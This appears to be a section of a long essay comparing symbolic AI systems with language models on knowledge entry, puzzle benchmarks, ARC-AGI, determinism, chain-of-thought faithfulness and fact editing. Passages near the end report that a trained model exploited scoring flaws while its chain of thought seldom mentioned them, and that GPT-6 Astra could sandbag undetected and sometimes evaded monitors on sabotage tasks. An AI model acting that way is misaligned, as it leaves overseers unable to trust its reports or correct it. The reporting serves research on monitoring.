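Writing down enough knowledge is much easier where people have already agreed on exact rules. Tax software applies thousands of provisions to millions of returns. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for medical records, defines hundreds of thousands of clinical terms in a restricted logic. Chip designers use programs to check that a circuit meets its specification before a factory makes it.

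An early legal example is "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program", a 1986 paper that became a model for later work on AI and law, according to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*. Much of the act sets conditions on where and when someone was born and who their parents were, and these translate well into logic. But the act also requires some applicants to be of "good character", and someone has to judge whether they meet that condition before a program can apply it.

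These successes weaken the claim that nobody can ever write down enough knowledge, but they offer little support for Cyc's original aim of covering common sense. In a bounded field, developers know roughly which questions to expect, so they can estimate the system's coverage and pass other questions to a person. Someone trying to cover common sense has no list of the questions to come.

Liu calculates that each assertion in Cyc cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 but only about $0.70 after 2015, when Cycorp concentrated on commercial work. Cyc's existing knowledge may have made new entries easier to add. Liu also suggests a simpler explanation, that business rules a company has already written down are easier to formalise than common sense.

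### Language models as authors of the rules

Lenat's plan always depended on a program that could read, and many such programs now exist. In 1995, he argued that statistics could not determine what "they" means in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Someone who knows a little about police and demonstrators can tell at once. Language models now resolve most sentences of this kind, although nobody entered rules about police for them.

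Liu concludes that if understanding such sentences requires common sense, and language models understand them better than Cyc does, then the models must have acquired some common sense from text alone. A defender of Cyc can reply that common sense stored in billions of weights is hard to inspect or rely on. That may be a good reason to want explicit rules, but it does not support Lenat's claim that people had to enter common sense by hand before a program could learn from text.

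Language models could draft the rules far more cheaply than ontologists can. Earlier software was too inaccurate for this. In 2006, reviewers judged that a system for translating English into Cyc's language got only about half of its sentences right. Language models do better, but in 2026 a leading system still changed the meaning of 19% of the mathematical statements it translated. Dou and colleagues' test comes closer to writing a knowledge base, because the models had to express whole statutes as Prolog rules. Two models from 2025 scored below 50 out of 100 on its hardest housing-law questions.

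"Horses have heads" is much easier to translate than a housing statute or a theorem, so a model would probably make fewer mistakes with common sense. But in a knowledge base the size of Cyc, even a 1% error rate would mean 300,000 wrong assertions. Unlike a mistake in a single chatbot answer, a wrong rule can affect every user whose question depends on it until someone corrects it.

Human review could remove most of these errors with a reasonable amount of work. As an invented example, suppose a model drafts a million rules and gets 10% of them wrong, and that reviewers spend five minutes on each rule and catch nine errors in ten. The review takes about 42 person-years, compared with about 670 to write the rules by hand at Lenat's 80 minutes each. It leaves 10,000 wrong rules, or 1%, though this number depends heavily on how many errors the reviewers miss. Hand-written rules are imperfect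 too, as the gaps in Lenat and Marcus's example of the smiling parent show.

Software can also do some of the checking. In 2009, researchers used simple programs to guess new facts from Wikipedia, had ResearchCyc reject those that conflicted with its existing knowledge, and expanded its common-sense knowledge by 30%. This method catches claims that contradict an existing rule, but it does not work for a missing exception, such as the penicillin allergy that a model might leave out of a hospital guideline, because the faulty rule may not contradict anything.

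Letting language models write the rules brings back some of the unreliability that explicit rules were meant to remove. The approach still works well for an insurance policy or a tax code, because a reviewer can compare each rule with the original text. Common sense has no original text, so a reviewer can only check a rule against their own knowledge. They could easily approve "animals have heads" without remembering that jellyfish don't have them.

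## How each kind of system copes with unfamiliar problems

A program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, needs three instructions. To move n disks from peg A to peg C, it moves the top n − 1 disks to peg B, moves the largest disk to C, and moves the other n − 1 disks on top of it. It handles each smaller stack the same way, so it works as well with 20 disks as with three. But if someone adds a rule that the smallest disk may never touch peg B, the program will break that rule within three moves and carry on. The new puzzle still has a solution, but a programmer has to write a different program to find it. A language model can take account of the new rule as soon as a user types it, but it may make an illegal move somewhere in a long solution to the original puzzle, and the text around the mistake will sound as confident as the rest.

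Critics of each approach call it brittle. A rule-based system may stop when no rule applies, or it may apply a rule to a case the rule's author did not foresee, often because nobody entered the relevant knowledge. A language model usually produces an answer whether or not the problem is familiar, so users get less warning that the answer may be wrong.

Case and Danger make a similar point in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, using a distinction from psychology. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has built up from past problems, while fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new kinds of problems efficiently. Efficiency matters because a program with unlimited time could solve any task by trying everything. They think symbolic and neural systems both do fine on crystallized intelligence but struggle with fluid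 intelligence.

### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested how language models perform as puzzles get longer. They chose puzzles over standard mathematics tests partly because models may have seen the answers to those tests in training. They could also lengthen a puzzle without changing its rules and check every move with a simulator.

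| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where accuracy began to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
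| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement | Between 4 and 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1, depending on its settings |

The researchers mainly compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with plain versions that do not generate a long chain of thought. They analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the plain models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on the largest ones.

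As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help, even though they then only had to follow the steps.

Solution length alone does not explain the failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong within 50 with twelve. It almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the model may have failed because the puzzle was unfamiliar.

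River Crossing with three pairs of people is very easy for a search program. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 2²ⁿ⁺¹ possible arrangements of the people and the boat for n pairs, many of them unsafe. Three pairs have only 128 arrangements, so a program could try them all almost instantly.

### Objections and replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is the best-known reply to Apple's paper. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and has corrected an error in its token calculations. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismisses the reply as an error-ridden joke, but one of its objections is clearly right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and Apple had marked models as failing those puzzles. In a revised version of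 Apple's paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited the test to fewer than six pairs. They argue that their conclusion still stands because most models failed with just three pairs.

Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a full solution needs roughly

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens

A twelve-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, while a thirteen-disk solution takes about 82,000. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where a solution takes only about 2,600. Lawsen suggests that models cut long answers short even when they have room to finish, and quotes one output to that effect. That can't explain the wrong moves, because the first illegal move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255.

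Random sampling is not the main cause either. When Apple's researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it failed on eight-disk puzzles. With sampling, it solved 18.2% of them and failed at nine disks.

*A model of errors in transformers* attributes the collapse to an accumulation of small errors rather than to a failure of reasoning. Its version of the test scrambled the disks' labels to stop models from reproducing a memorised solution, and accuracy still collapsed as the error model predicted. This fits the million-step Tower of Hanoi run, in which a small model succeeded because a program checked its votes on every move. It also fits the temperature-zero result, since a model can get a move wrong without random sampling.

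Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials to estimate the accuracy precisely. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data and that they wanted to test the reasoning itself. Lawsen's test is more relevant to someone who only needs the answer, but it is weak evidence of how models would do on a new puzzle for which nobody has published a program.

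Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, which removed the problem of long outputs, but the model still struggled at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule or reaching the goal.

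River Crossing gave the opposite result. Gemini reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle can be solved by repeating a simple cycle in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. Every step is safe because no actor leaves their own agent. With five pairs and three seats, there are far fewer ways to succeed. This supports Lawsen's view that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

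Changing a familiar puzzle can also make a model fail. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes an 18-disk Tower of Hanoi in which the number of times each disk moves must match the Fibonacci sequence. This is impossible, because the first 18 Fibonacci numbers add up to 6,764 and 18 disks need at least 262,143 moves. The model suggested that the task was impossible, but then kept repeating that it might be missing "a key insight". This is only one case, and the failure was easy to see.

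Most published tests of Apple's puzzles used models from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear how today's strongest models would do. Models that now solve nearly all of FrontierMath could probably handle larger puzzles than the tested models could. The 2025 results are better evidence of how accuracy can collapse than of the puzzle size at which current models fail.

### A robot that stacks blocks

Marcus thinks a newer study from Tufts University vindicates Apple's. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm a version of the Tower of Hanoi with numbered blocks in place of disks. They compared π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that converts camera images and a written instruction into movements, with a neurosymbolic system that used a symbolic planner to choose the moves and small neural networks to carry them out. One version of π0 received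 only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received each step of a correct plan.

| | VLA, whole task | VLA, given each step | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at moving one block | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 hours 26 minutes | 39 hours 42 minutes | 34 minutes |
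| Training energy, in megajoules | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |

None of the systems was trained on the four-block game. The neurosymbolic system used about 1% as much training energy as either vision-language-action model (VLA), not counting the energy used for π0's original training.

*Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, by Lorang, Lu and colleagues, describes a system that learned the rules of a game without anyone writing them in. It learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a single block and a record of which arrangements could lead to which others. People label each type of action and match pictures that show the same arrangement. The software joins these into a graph and searches for the simplest set of rules that would produce exactly that graph. An existing general-purpose planner then uses the rules to find a sequence of moves.

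The planner therefore received a good deal of structure indirectly. The method assumes that the graph is complete and correct, so if no link shows a larger block going onto a smaller one, the software can infer that the move is illegal. If people forgot to record a legal move, the system might learn to forbid that too. The VLAs trained on 300 demonstrations, half of them full three-block games, but had no graph and had to work out the rules from examples.

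Planning also does not explain most of the difference in the three-block game. The VLA that received a correct plan never finished, and Duggan and colleagues attribute the other VLA's failures mainly to poor movements, such as missed grasps. The game takes seven moves. If each had the same independent chance of success as a single move in the first row of the table, the expected success rates would be

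VLA, whole task: 0.87⁷ ≈ 38%

Neurosymbolic system: 0.99⁷ ≈ 93%

These are close to the actual results of 34% and 95%. The VLA's moves were not independent, since most games that got past the early steps went on to succeed, but the calculation suggests that much of the neurosymbolic system's lead comes from executing individual moves more reliably.

The four-block game is better evidence of a failure to adapt. The first block should go to the middle platform, but both VLAs tended to carry it to the right, as in the three-block game. One of them did this even though its instructions named the middle platform. The neurosymbolic system could make a new plan from the rules it had learned.

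So the study supports dividing the work between a planner and learned movements, but it offers little support for Apple's conclusions about language models that reason in text. Duggan and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a planner. Given an explanation of the rules and pictures of the start and goal, it produced an optimal plan in 84% of 50 trials and an invalid one in the other 16%. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans. Marcus concedes that the neurosymbolic system is purpose-built and says he would like a general one.

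The energy savings also depend on how much of the work the neural network still does. In the three-block game, the neurosymbolic system used about a tenth as much energy per attempt as the VLA given only the overall instruction. On real robots, *SkipVLA* (2026) added a classical planner to two newer VLAs, which still did part of the work. Adding the planner cut energy use per successful trial by 29.1% for one VLA and 52.4% for the other.

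### Learning a rule from a few examples

A system solving the Tower of Hanoi gets the rules or a long demonstration of the moves, whereas the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, require a system to find a rule from very little evidence. Each task in the first two versions shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, but all the rules use ideas that nearly everyone understands, such as movement, counting and sameness. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, removed tasks that a program could solve by brute force, and most of its tasks combine two or more rules.

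Case and Danger built AlexNot, a solver with no neural network, to see how far symbolic methods could go. It looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. In outline, it prefers the program with the lowest total of

length of the program + length of the corrections needed to match the examples

Suppose a red square moves two cells to the right in every example. The program "move red shapes two cells right" might take 20 bits and need no corrections. "Change nothing" might take 2 bits but need 60 bits of corrections, or 62 in total. A program that listed the colour of every cell might take 400 bits, and it would match the examples perfectly but give no answer for a new grid. The preference for short programs therefore favours rules that carry over to new cases.

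There are far too many possible programs to try them all. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, guided by pattern-matchers, which keeps promising programs, alters them and repeats. For example, if a shape looks the same in both grids but has changed position, the search might try movements first. AlexNot also keeps several candidate programs instead of just one, and a person can read every program it finds. The standard mathematical version of keeping several candidates gives each program a weight proportional to 2^(−total length in bits), so a program that is two bits longer gets a quarter of the weight.

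| System | ARC-AGI-2 test set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Public | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| Poetiq's system, using GPT-5.2 | Public | 75% | Under $8 |
| NVARC | Private | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | Contest leaderboard | 31.53% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 95.0% | Not given |

Astra's score comes from OpenAI's own table and is not directly comparable with AlexNot's, because anyone can download the public tasks, and developers can adjust their systems to them, even by accident. The organisers keep the private tasks hidden for a contest in which programs run without internet access. A company's model normally runs on the company's own servers, so the organisers test it on a semi-private set, which they don't publish but must send to those servers.

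Case and Danger describe AlexNot's score as on par with the top three in the 2025 contest. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, lists third place at 12.6%, but on the private set. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq, a startup, used the public tasks, so its result allows a closer comparison. Poetiq's system solved more than five times as many tasks as AlexNot and may have cost up to about 230,000 times as much per task. AlexNot is very cheap to run, but it can't solve 87% of the tasks.

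Combining AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, raised the score from 24.0% to 31.53%. If AlexNot solved 13.33% of the contest tasks as well, just over half of its correct answers were on tasks NVARC missed. This estimate is rough because the leaderboard and the final 2025 results may not use the same tasks. Still, the gain suggests the two systems fail on different problems, which is a good reason to combine them. Case and Danger draw the same conclusion and do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

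The scores are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't find rules they haven't seen before. A critic can object that the rules in ARC-AGI-2 are new but the format is not, and that developers have had years to train models on similar grids. AlexNot's developers also chose its pattern-matchers with the format in mind. Neither system's score shows how well it would handle a different kind of problem. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to find equations in measurements from physics, the life sciences and business, but this required a separate version, AlexNot-ODE. A general model like Astra can attempt a grid, a proof or a tax question without new code.

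### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, changed the format to small interactive games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The best language model scored about 0.5% at launch, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves.

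Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. The 37-point gap suggests that many of Astra's failures came from losing track of what it had already learned in a game, rather than from being unable to work out the rules. That would fit the Tower of Hanoi results, where a model that knew the method still made mistakes in a long solution.

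The rise within six months makes it hard to argue that language models can solve only problems like those in their training data. But it doesn't show that generation is the only way to solve such games. Case and Danger have published only a design sketch for extending AlexNot to these games.

### Changing one thing at a time

None of these tests separates the effects of length and novelty. Researchers could do so by inventing a puzzle, keeping it secret until the test, and changing one feature at a time. The table shows the results expected under each position.

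| Change | Rule-based program | Language model writing out each step | Language model writing rules for a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solution with ten times as many moves | Still correct, if it has enough time | Less accurate | Still correct, if the solver has enough time |
| The same rules in a different story | Fails until someone enters the new description | About as accurate | Correct if the translation is |
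| One new rule | Fails until someone changes the program | Slightly less accurate | Correct if the translation is |

The researchers should also record the cost, the hours people spent adapting each system, and whether the system gave any sign that its answer might be wrong.

If a language model stayed accurate on longer and longer versions of a completely new puzzle without calling on a solver, Marcus's reading of Apple's results would no longer apply to current models. Critics of symbolic systems would have to drop much of their criticism that such systems are brittle if one incorporated the puzzle's new rule without a programmer's help.

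## Whether the reasoning can be repeated, traced and corrected

When software recommends the wrong drug, a hospital's engineers need to reproduce the mistake, find its cause and stop it from happening again. These steps can be difficult even with an accurate system, and which one is hardest depends on the kind of system.

### Why the likeliest token can change

A language model's answers can vary even when developers set its temperature parameter to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 test in which researchers gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both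 are true, but the same kind of variation could also lead a model to answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. The order it uses may depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a sum that the chip splits between two processing units when it has one request, but not when it has four:

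One request: (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

Four requests: ((1000 + 4) + 4) + 4 → 1000

A user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The effect on a token's score is usually tiny, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers generated alone with answers generated in changing batches of requests. The two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most had almost nothing in common.

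Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. This made generation slower. In a separate test, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Deterministic requests can also slow down other users' requests. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, Gond and colleagues found that the server's output dropped from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

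Methods with less overhead followed in 2026. Gond and colleagues' system generates text at full speed, recomputes it in blocks of a fixed size and redoes any part that doesn't match. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast arithmetic but fill every batch to the same size during generation, which raised output by 15–324% over fixed-order arithmetic. Their guarantee does not cover a change of hardware or software version, so engineers may have to keep the old hardware and software to reproduce an old answer.

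Existing "deterministic" modes do not always work either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. With one small model, Gemma3-4B, every configuration tested gave different token scores in some cases, for instance when the server reused stored work from an earlier request, though different scores do not always lead to a different token. Qin and colleagues then built an engine with a machine-checked proof of determinism. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it ran more slowly than the other programs' default modes. Text generation therefore does not have to vary at temperature zero, but preventing the variation takes engineering work.

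### The same question in other words

A model that always gives the same answer to the same words may give a different answer if the user rephrases the question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics, always taking the most likely token. Average accuracy usually fell by no more than about five points, but on up to 23% of the questions in a test, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings. On up to 47%, at least two wordings of the same question led to conflicting results.

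Some of these changes are less serious than they sound, because the factual tests grade "not attempted" separately from "incorrect". On one of them, GPT-3.5's grade changed for 21.8% of the questions. It got 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% right by majority, so at most 15.9% can have changed to or from "correct". The rest changed between "incorrect" and "not attempted". Faghih and colleagues also didn't test any models from 2026. Still, their results are good evidence that a single correct answer is a poor guide to how a model will handle another user's wording.

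A symbolic system treats two wordings alike if they translate into the same formula. If a language model does the translating, a change in wording can still change the formula.

### Solvers that run out of time

Symbolic programs can also be sensitive to irrelevant changes, because they usually have to stop after a set time. The best measurements are of SMT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a logical formula that may include arithmetic. Engineers use them to prove that software meets its specification. In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) took 17,043 queries from six verification projects and made variants by renaming symbols, reordering statements or changing the solver's random seed, none of which affects what follows from the premises.

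A query counted as unstable if the solver could prove some variants within a minute but not others. With the newest solver version, 2.6% of the queries were unstable, and 5% in the worst project. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) created variants only by reordering statements. By their somewhat different definition, up to 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable. With Z3, a widely used solver, 29% of a set of hard queries were unstable.

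The order of the statements matters because it influences which possibilities the solver tries first. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) traces one kind of failure to the way solvers limit how deeply they apply general rules, and reports a change that reduced such failures by 94% on Mariposa's unstable queries. *Sundance* (2026) still calls instability a major challenge that no existing technique fully solves.

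An unstable solver normally fails to answer, while a language model given a new wording may answer wrongly. A program loses the solver's advantage if it treats a failed search as proof that a statement is false. Suppose an engine assumes that a patient has no allergy unless it can derive one within ten seconds. If the derivation takes nine seconds when the computer is quiet and eleven when it is busy, the engine could forbid a drug in the first case and permit it in the second. Some solvers can limit the work done instead of the time, but Zhou and colleagues note that these solvers often count only part of the work.

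### What a chain of thought leaves out

A symbolic engine's derivation is the cause of its answer. If someone deletes a premise that every derivation of an answer needs, the engine can no longer reach that answer. This is why Cyc can give the source of each rule it used.

A chain of thought can affect a language model's answer, but it may omit something else that influenced the answer, or the model might have given the same answer without the chain of thought. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

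In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations leave out things that influenced their answers. They biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 toward particular answers, either by showing them example questions whose correct answer was always (A) or by having the user suggest an answer. These biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. They read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

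In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings its chain of thought mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

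Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested how much a language model's answer depends on its chain of thought by cutting the chain short. The chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

Defenders of chains of thought can reply that hints and school science questions are easy cases, because a model can use a hint or answer such a question without written steps. A transformer probably can't track a long series of swapped cups that way, so if it writes out the steps and gets the right answer, the answer very likely depended on them. This is a good argument for reading the text when a task is hard. Reading it is weaker protection against a simple bad motive or a shortcut, which a model can act on without working anything out.

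### GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought

Developers read chains of thought partly to catch misbehaviour, and they call a model monitorable if this works. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI calls the decline "substantial" in the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

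These findings come mostly from tests where people told Astra to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text. It thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit the argument about written steps. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there could get fewer flags without behaving better.

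Looped transformers could further reduce how much of a language model's reasoning people can read. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses this design, in which the network passes its internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

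OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. One candidate is interpretability research, which examines the vectors and weights directly. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, a correct method that schools teach but that the model had not used.

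The same researchers wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Keller and Eisenmann also judge that such methods are still far from explaining everything language models do. Developers of non-generative learned models depend on these methods even more, because those models usually produce no intermediate text to read.

### Derivations too long to understand

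A derivation can be complete without anyone being able to understand it. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle a question about colouring whole numbers red or blue. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured so that no three that satisfy a² + b² = c² are all the same colour, but the numbers up to 7,825 can't. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, which would take more than 6,000 years to read at 1,000 characters a second without stopping.

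Another program can check such a proof, which is enough for people who only want to know whether the result follows, but the check does not give them a reason they can understand. Lenat and Marcus ask that an explanation be concise and leave out details the user already knows. However, someone has to decide what to leave out, and a bad summary of a sound derivation can still mislead.

In practice, the number of premises often matters more than the number of steps. A derivation with 5,000 steps might rest on only 20 facts and rules, which a program can list. A doctor could check that list for a doubtful allergy record without following the steps. In a hybrid system, the list goes back only to the translated statements, so the doctor also has to compare them with the original record. The doctor would also learn little from the list if the model does its real reasoning in ordinary text, as the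 most accurate of the models that write Prolog does.

### Withdrawing a premise

Engineers who find a wrong premise also need to remove its effects. A truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, does this by recording the support for each conclusion. If a hospital discovers that a patient's penicillin allergy was recorded by mistake, the system can withdraw the conclusions that depended on the allergy and keep any that have other support.

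| Statement | Support | After the allergy is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Maria has the infection | Laboratory test | Stays |
| Maria is allergic to penicillin | Old record | Withdrawn |
| Maria is allergic to latex | Skin test | Stays |
| Maria must not receive amoxicillin | Penicillin allergy | Falls |
| Maria should receive the alternative drug | The infection, and the ban on amoxicillin | Falls |
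| Maria should wear an allergy wristband | Either allergy | Stays, because of the latex allergy |
| Maria may receive amoxicillin | The infection, and no known penicillin allergy | Becomes a new conclusion |

The program withdraws the record, then every conclusion that has lost its last support, and repeats this until nothing changes. It also has to check for circular support. If another rule forbade amoxicillin to anyone on the alternative drug, the ban and the recommendation would support each other, and both could remain after the record was withdrawn. The program therefore keeps a conclusion only if it can trace the support back to a premise.

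Withdrawing a conclusion does not undo what people have done because of it. Lenat and Marcus suggest that in critical applications, a system may have to notify people when it retracts an earlier answer. It would need a record of who received which answer, as well as the record of what supports each conclusion.

### Editing a fact in a neural network

Although a language model has no separate entry for each fact, researchers have found ways to change particular facts by adjusting a few of its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues treat one layer of the network as a table W that converts a key k, such as a vector for the Eiffel Tower, into a value Wk that leads to "Paris". To make the model answer "Rome", they calculate a new value v* and change the table. In its simplest form, the change is

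W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

This gives W′k = v*, as intended. For any other key k′, however, the value also moves:

W′k′ = Wk′ + (v* − Wk) × (k·k′) / (k·k)

If the vector for the Louvre overlaps with the one for the Eiffel Tower by 10%, correcting the Eiffel Tower's value also moves the Louvre's value by 10% of the correction. The full method uses statistics about other keys to reduce this effect, but it can't remove it because the network stores many facts in the same weights.

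When the method edited a single fact in GPT-2 XL, it made the new fact more probable than the old one in almost every test. The edits had little measured effect on related subjects that should not have changed. For those subjects, the true answer was more probable than the edited one 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit.

A bigger problem is that editing a fact in a language model often fails to change the conclusions that depend on it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested such inferences in *MQuAKE* (2023). After being edited with one method, GPT-J recalled about 97% of the edited facts but correctly answered only about 8% of the multi-step questions that depended on them. Before editing, it had correctly answered 43% of such questions using the original facts. In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues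 found that as edits accumulate, a model forgets earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks, first gradually and then abruptly.

These tests used small models from 2022 or earlier, and larger ones may do better. Developers can also put the corrected fact into the prompt instead of editing the weights. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that this method handled the consequences of a change better than the editing methods they tested. But the software must supply the fact every time it is relevant, often from a separate database, and the old fact stays in the weights.

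### How far a rule change spreads

Changing one rule in a large knowledge base can have far-reaching effects, even if the developer leaves every other rule alone. For example, Cyc treats unlinked groups of living things as having no members in common by default, so deleting the only link between dogs and mammals would make it conclude that no dog is a mammal.

Stored copies create another risk, because a change to one "is located in" link has to reach every result that Cyc has worked out from it in advance. Adding an unrelated rule may also cause a proof that used to work to run out of time. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attribute 78% of the instability in existing sets of verification queries to statements irrelevant to the proof. This evidence comes from software verification, and nobody has published a comparable measurement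 for Cyc.

Developers of both symbolic and neural systems can keep the old version, ask the same set of questions before and after each change, and restore the old version if the results get worse. Symbolic systems have the further advantage of recording what supports each stored conclusion, so developers can find the conclusions that used the old rule. These records do not list the wrong conclusions that a new rule will make possible, so testing is still necessary.

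The table compares the systems on the three properties.

| System | Can people repeat the reasoning? | Can they trace it? | Can they correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Yes, unless a time limit or random seed changes the search | Yes, though the derivation may be too long to understand | Yes, by changing a statement and withdrawing what depended on it; default rules can spread the effects |
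| Generative | Yes, at some cost in speed and with the same hardware and software; a new wording may still change the answer | Partly; a chain of thought can omit causes, and researchers can explain only some of the internal steps | With difficulty; edits often fail to reach related conclusions, and facts in the prompt have to be supplied each time |
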